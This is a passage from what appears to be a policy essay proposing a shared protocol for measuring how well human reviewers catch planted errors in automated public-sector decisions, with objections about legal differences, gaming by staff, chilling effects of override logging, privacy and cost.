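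The weight *w* is higher when true catch rates vary more between sites or when a site has more planted errors. Suppose the average rate is 50%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one site catches 70% of its 50 planted errors. The weight is then about two-thirds, and the site's adjusted rate is 63%. If the site caught 70% of 400 errors, its adjusted rate would be 69%, because chance is less likely to explain such a good result.

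The adjustment protects small offices from extreme rankings, but it can also hide an office that performs very badly, so the protocol should require each site to publish its own counts next to the adjusted rate. Pooling also makes little sense for sites with very different tasks, such as a bail court and a cardiology ward, because their average detection rate would describe neither.

### Objections to a shared protocol

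A small common core could accommodate differences in laws and tasks. Every site would use the same event definition and publish the same counts, then add whatever its own work required. Spanish police, for instance, cannot lower a VioGén score, while a judge can depart from a recommendation in either direction. The police would report no downward overrides, with a code showing that the rules forbid them.

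Even with the core, some comparisons would be unfair. If Italian officials caught 60% of planted errors and German officials caught 50%, the Italians might be better reviewers, or Italian law might give them more evidence to check. Sites with similar tasks, powers and software could compare their results directly. For other sites, the protocol would mainly show why their figures differ, which might not satisfy a ministry that wants a ranking.

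A second worry is that agencies will learn to pass the tests. Staff may warn each other about a suspicious file, and managers may coach them on the common errors. An outside body could keep the planted errors secret, use each for a limited time and place them at random in the ordinary queue. But if it replaced them all every year, scores might improve only because the new errors were easier. It should therefore keep some for several years and check whether scores on these rise faster than scores on new ones.

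Random rechecks of real cases by a blind panel provide another safeguard. If officials catch 90% of planted errors but only 50% of the errors the panel finds, they may have learned to recognise the planted cases, or the planted errors may have been too easy to spot. In either case, the office should not publish 90% as its normal detection rate. Regulators should also avoid setting a target for override rates, because staff could meet it by changing trivial details.

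Recording overrides could discourage them. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the Polish employment service, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change. A trainer reportedly warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The authority concludes that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question a system. This is a serious problem for the EDPS's advice to record all overrides and report performance measures to management.

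The protocol should record agreement with automated decisions as thoroughly as disagreement, so that accepting them is not always the safer choice for reviewers. Offices could require short reasons for a random sample of both. They could give managers only team results, leave individual results with an independent auditor, and step in only when someone repeatedly made serious mistakes. The Dutch authority also wants reviewers to be free to disagree without being punished for a mistake, but it does not propose removing all consequences for bad decisions.

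Applicants need protection too. In a small town, a count showing one overridden refusal for a self-employed claimant with a disability could identify that person to the neighbours. The detailed log should stay at the site, which would send out only counts and combine very small groups. The log cannot be completely anonymous because analysts need a code for each reviewer to calculate the design effect, but they can do that on site. The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need, and the same rule could apply to the auditors on the panel.

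The hardest objection to answer is that small agencies lack the staff time and caseload for these measurements. If two experts each recheck 400 files at half an hour per file, the work takes 400 hours, or ten full-time weeks. An office with 5,000 cases a year that planted one error in every 100 cases would have only 50 results after a year. It would need almost eight years to reach 390, and by then it would probably have replaced its software.

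Several small offices could share a panel and a set of planted errors, and pool their results each year. They could also test less often where a mistake does little harm, in line with the EDPS's view that oversight should be proportionate to risk. An office that cannot afford even this could start by publishing the six counts from its log, which would cost little once the software records them. It would not know how many errors its officials catch, but other offices could see what its override rate includes.
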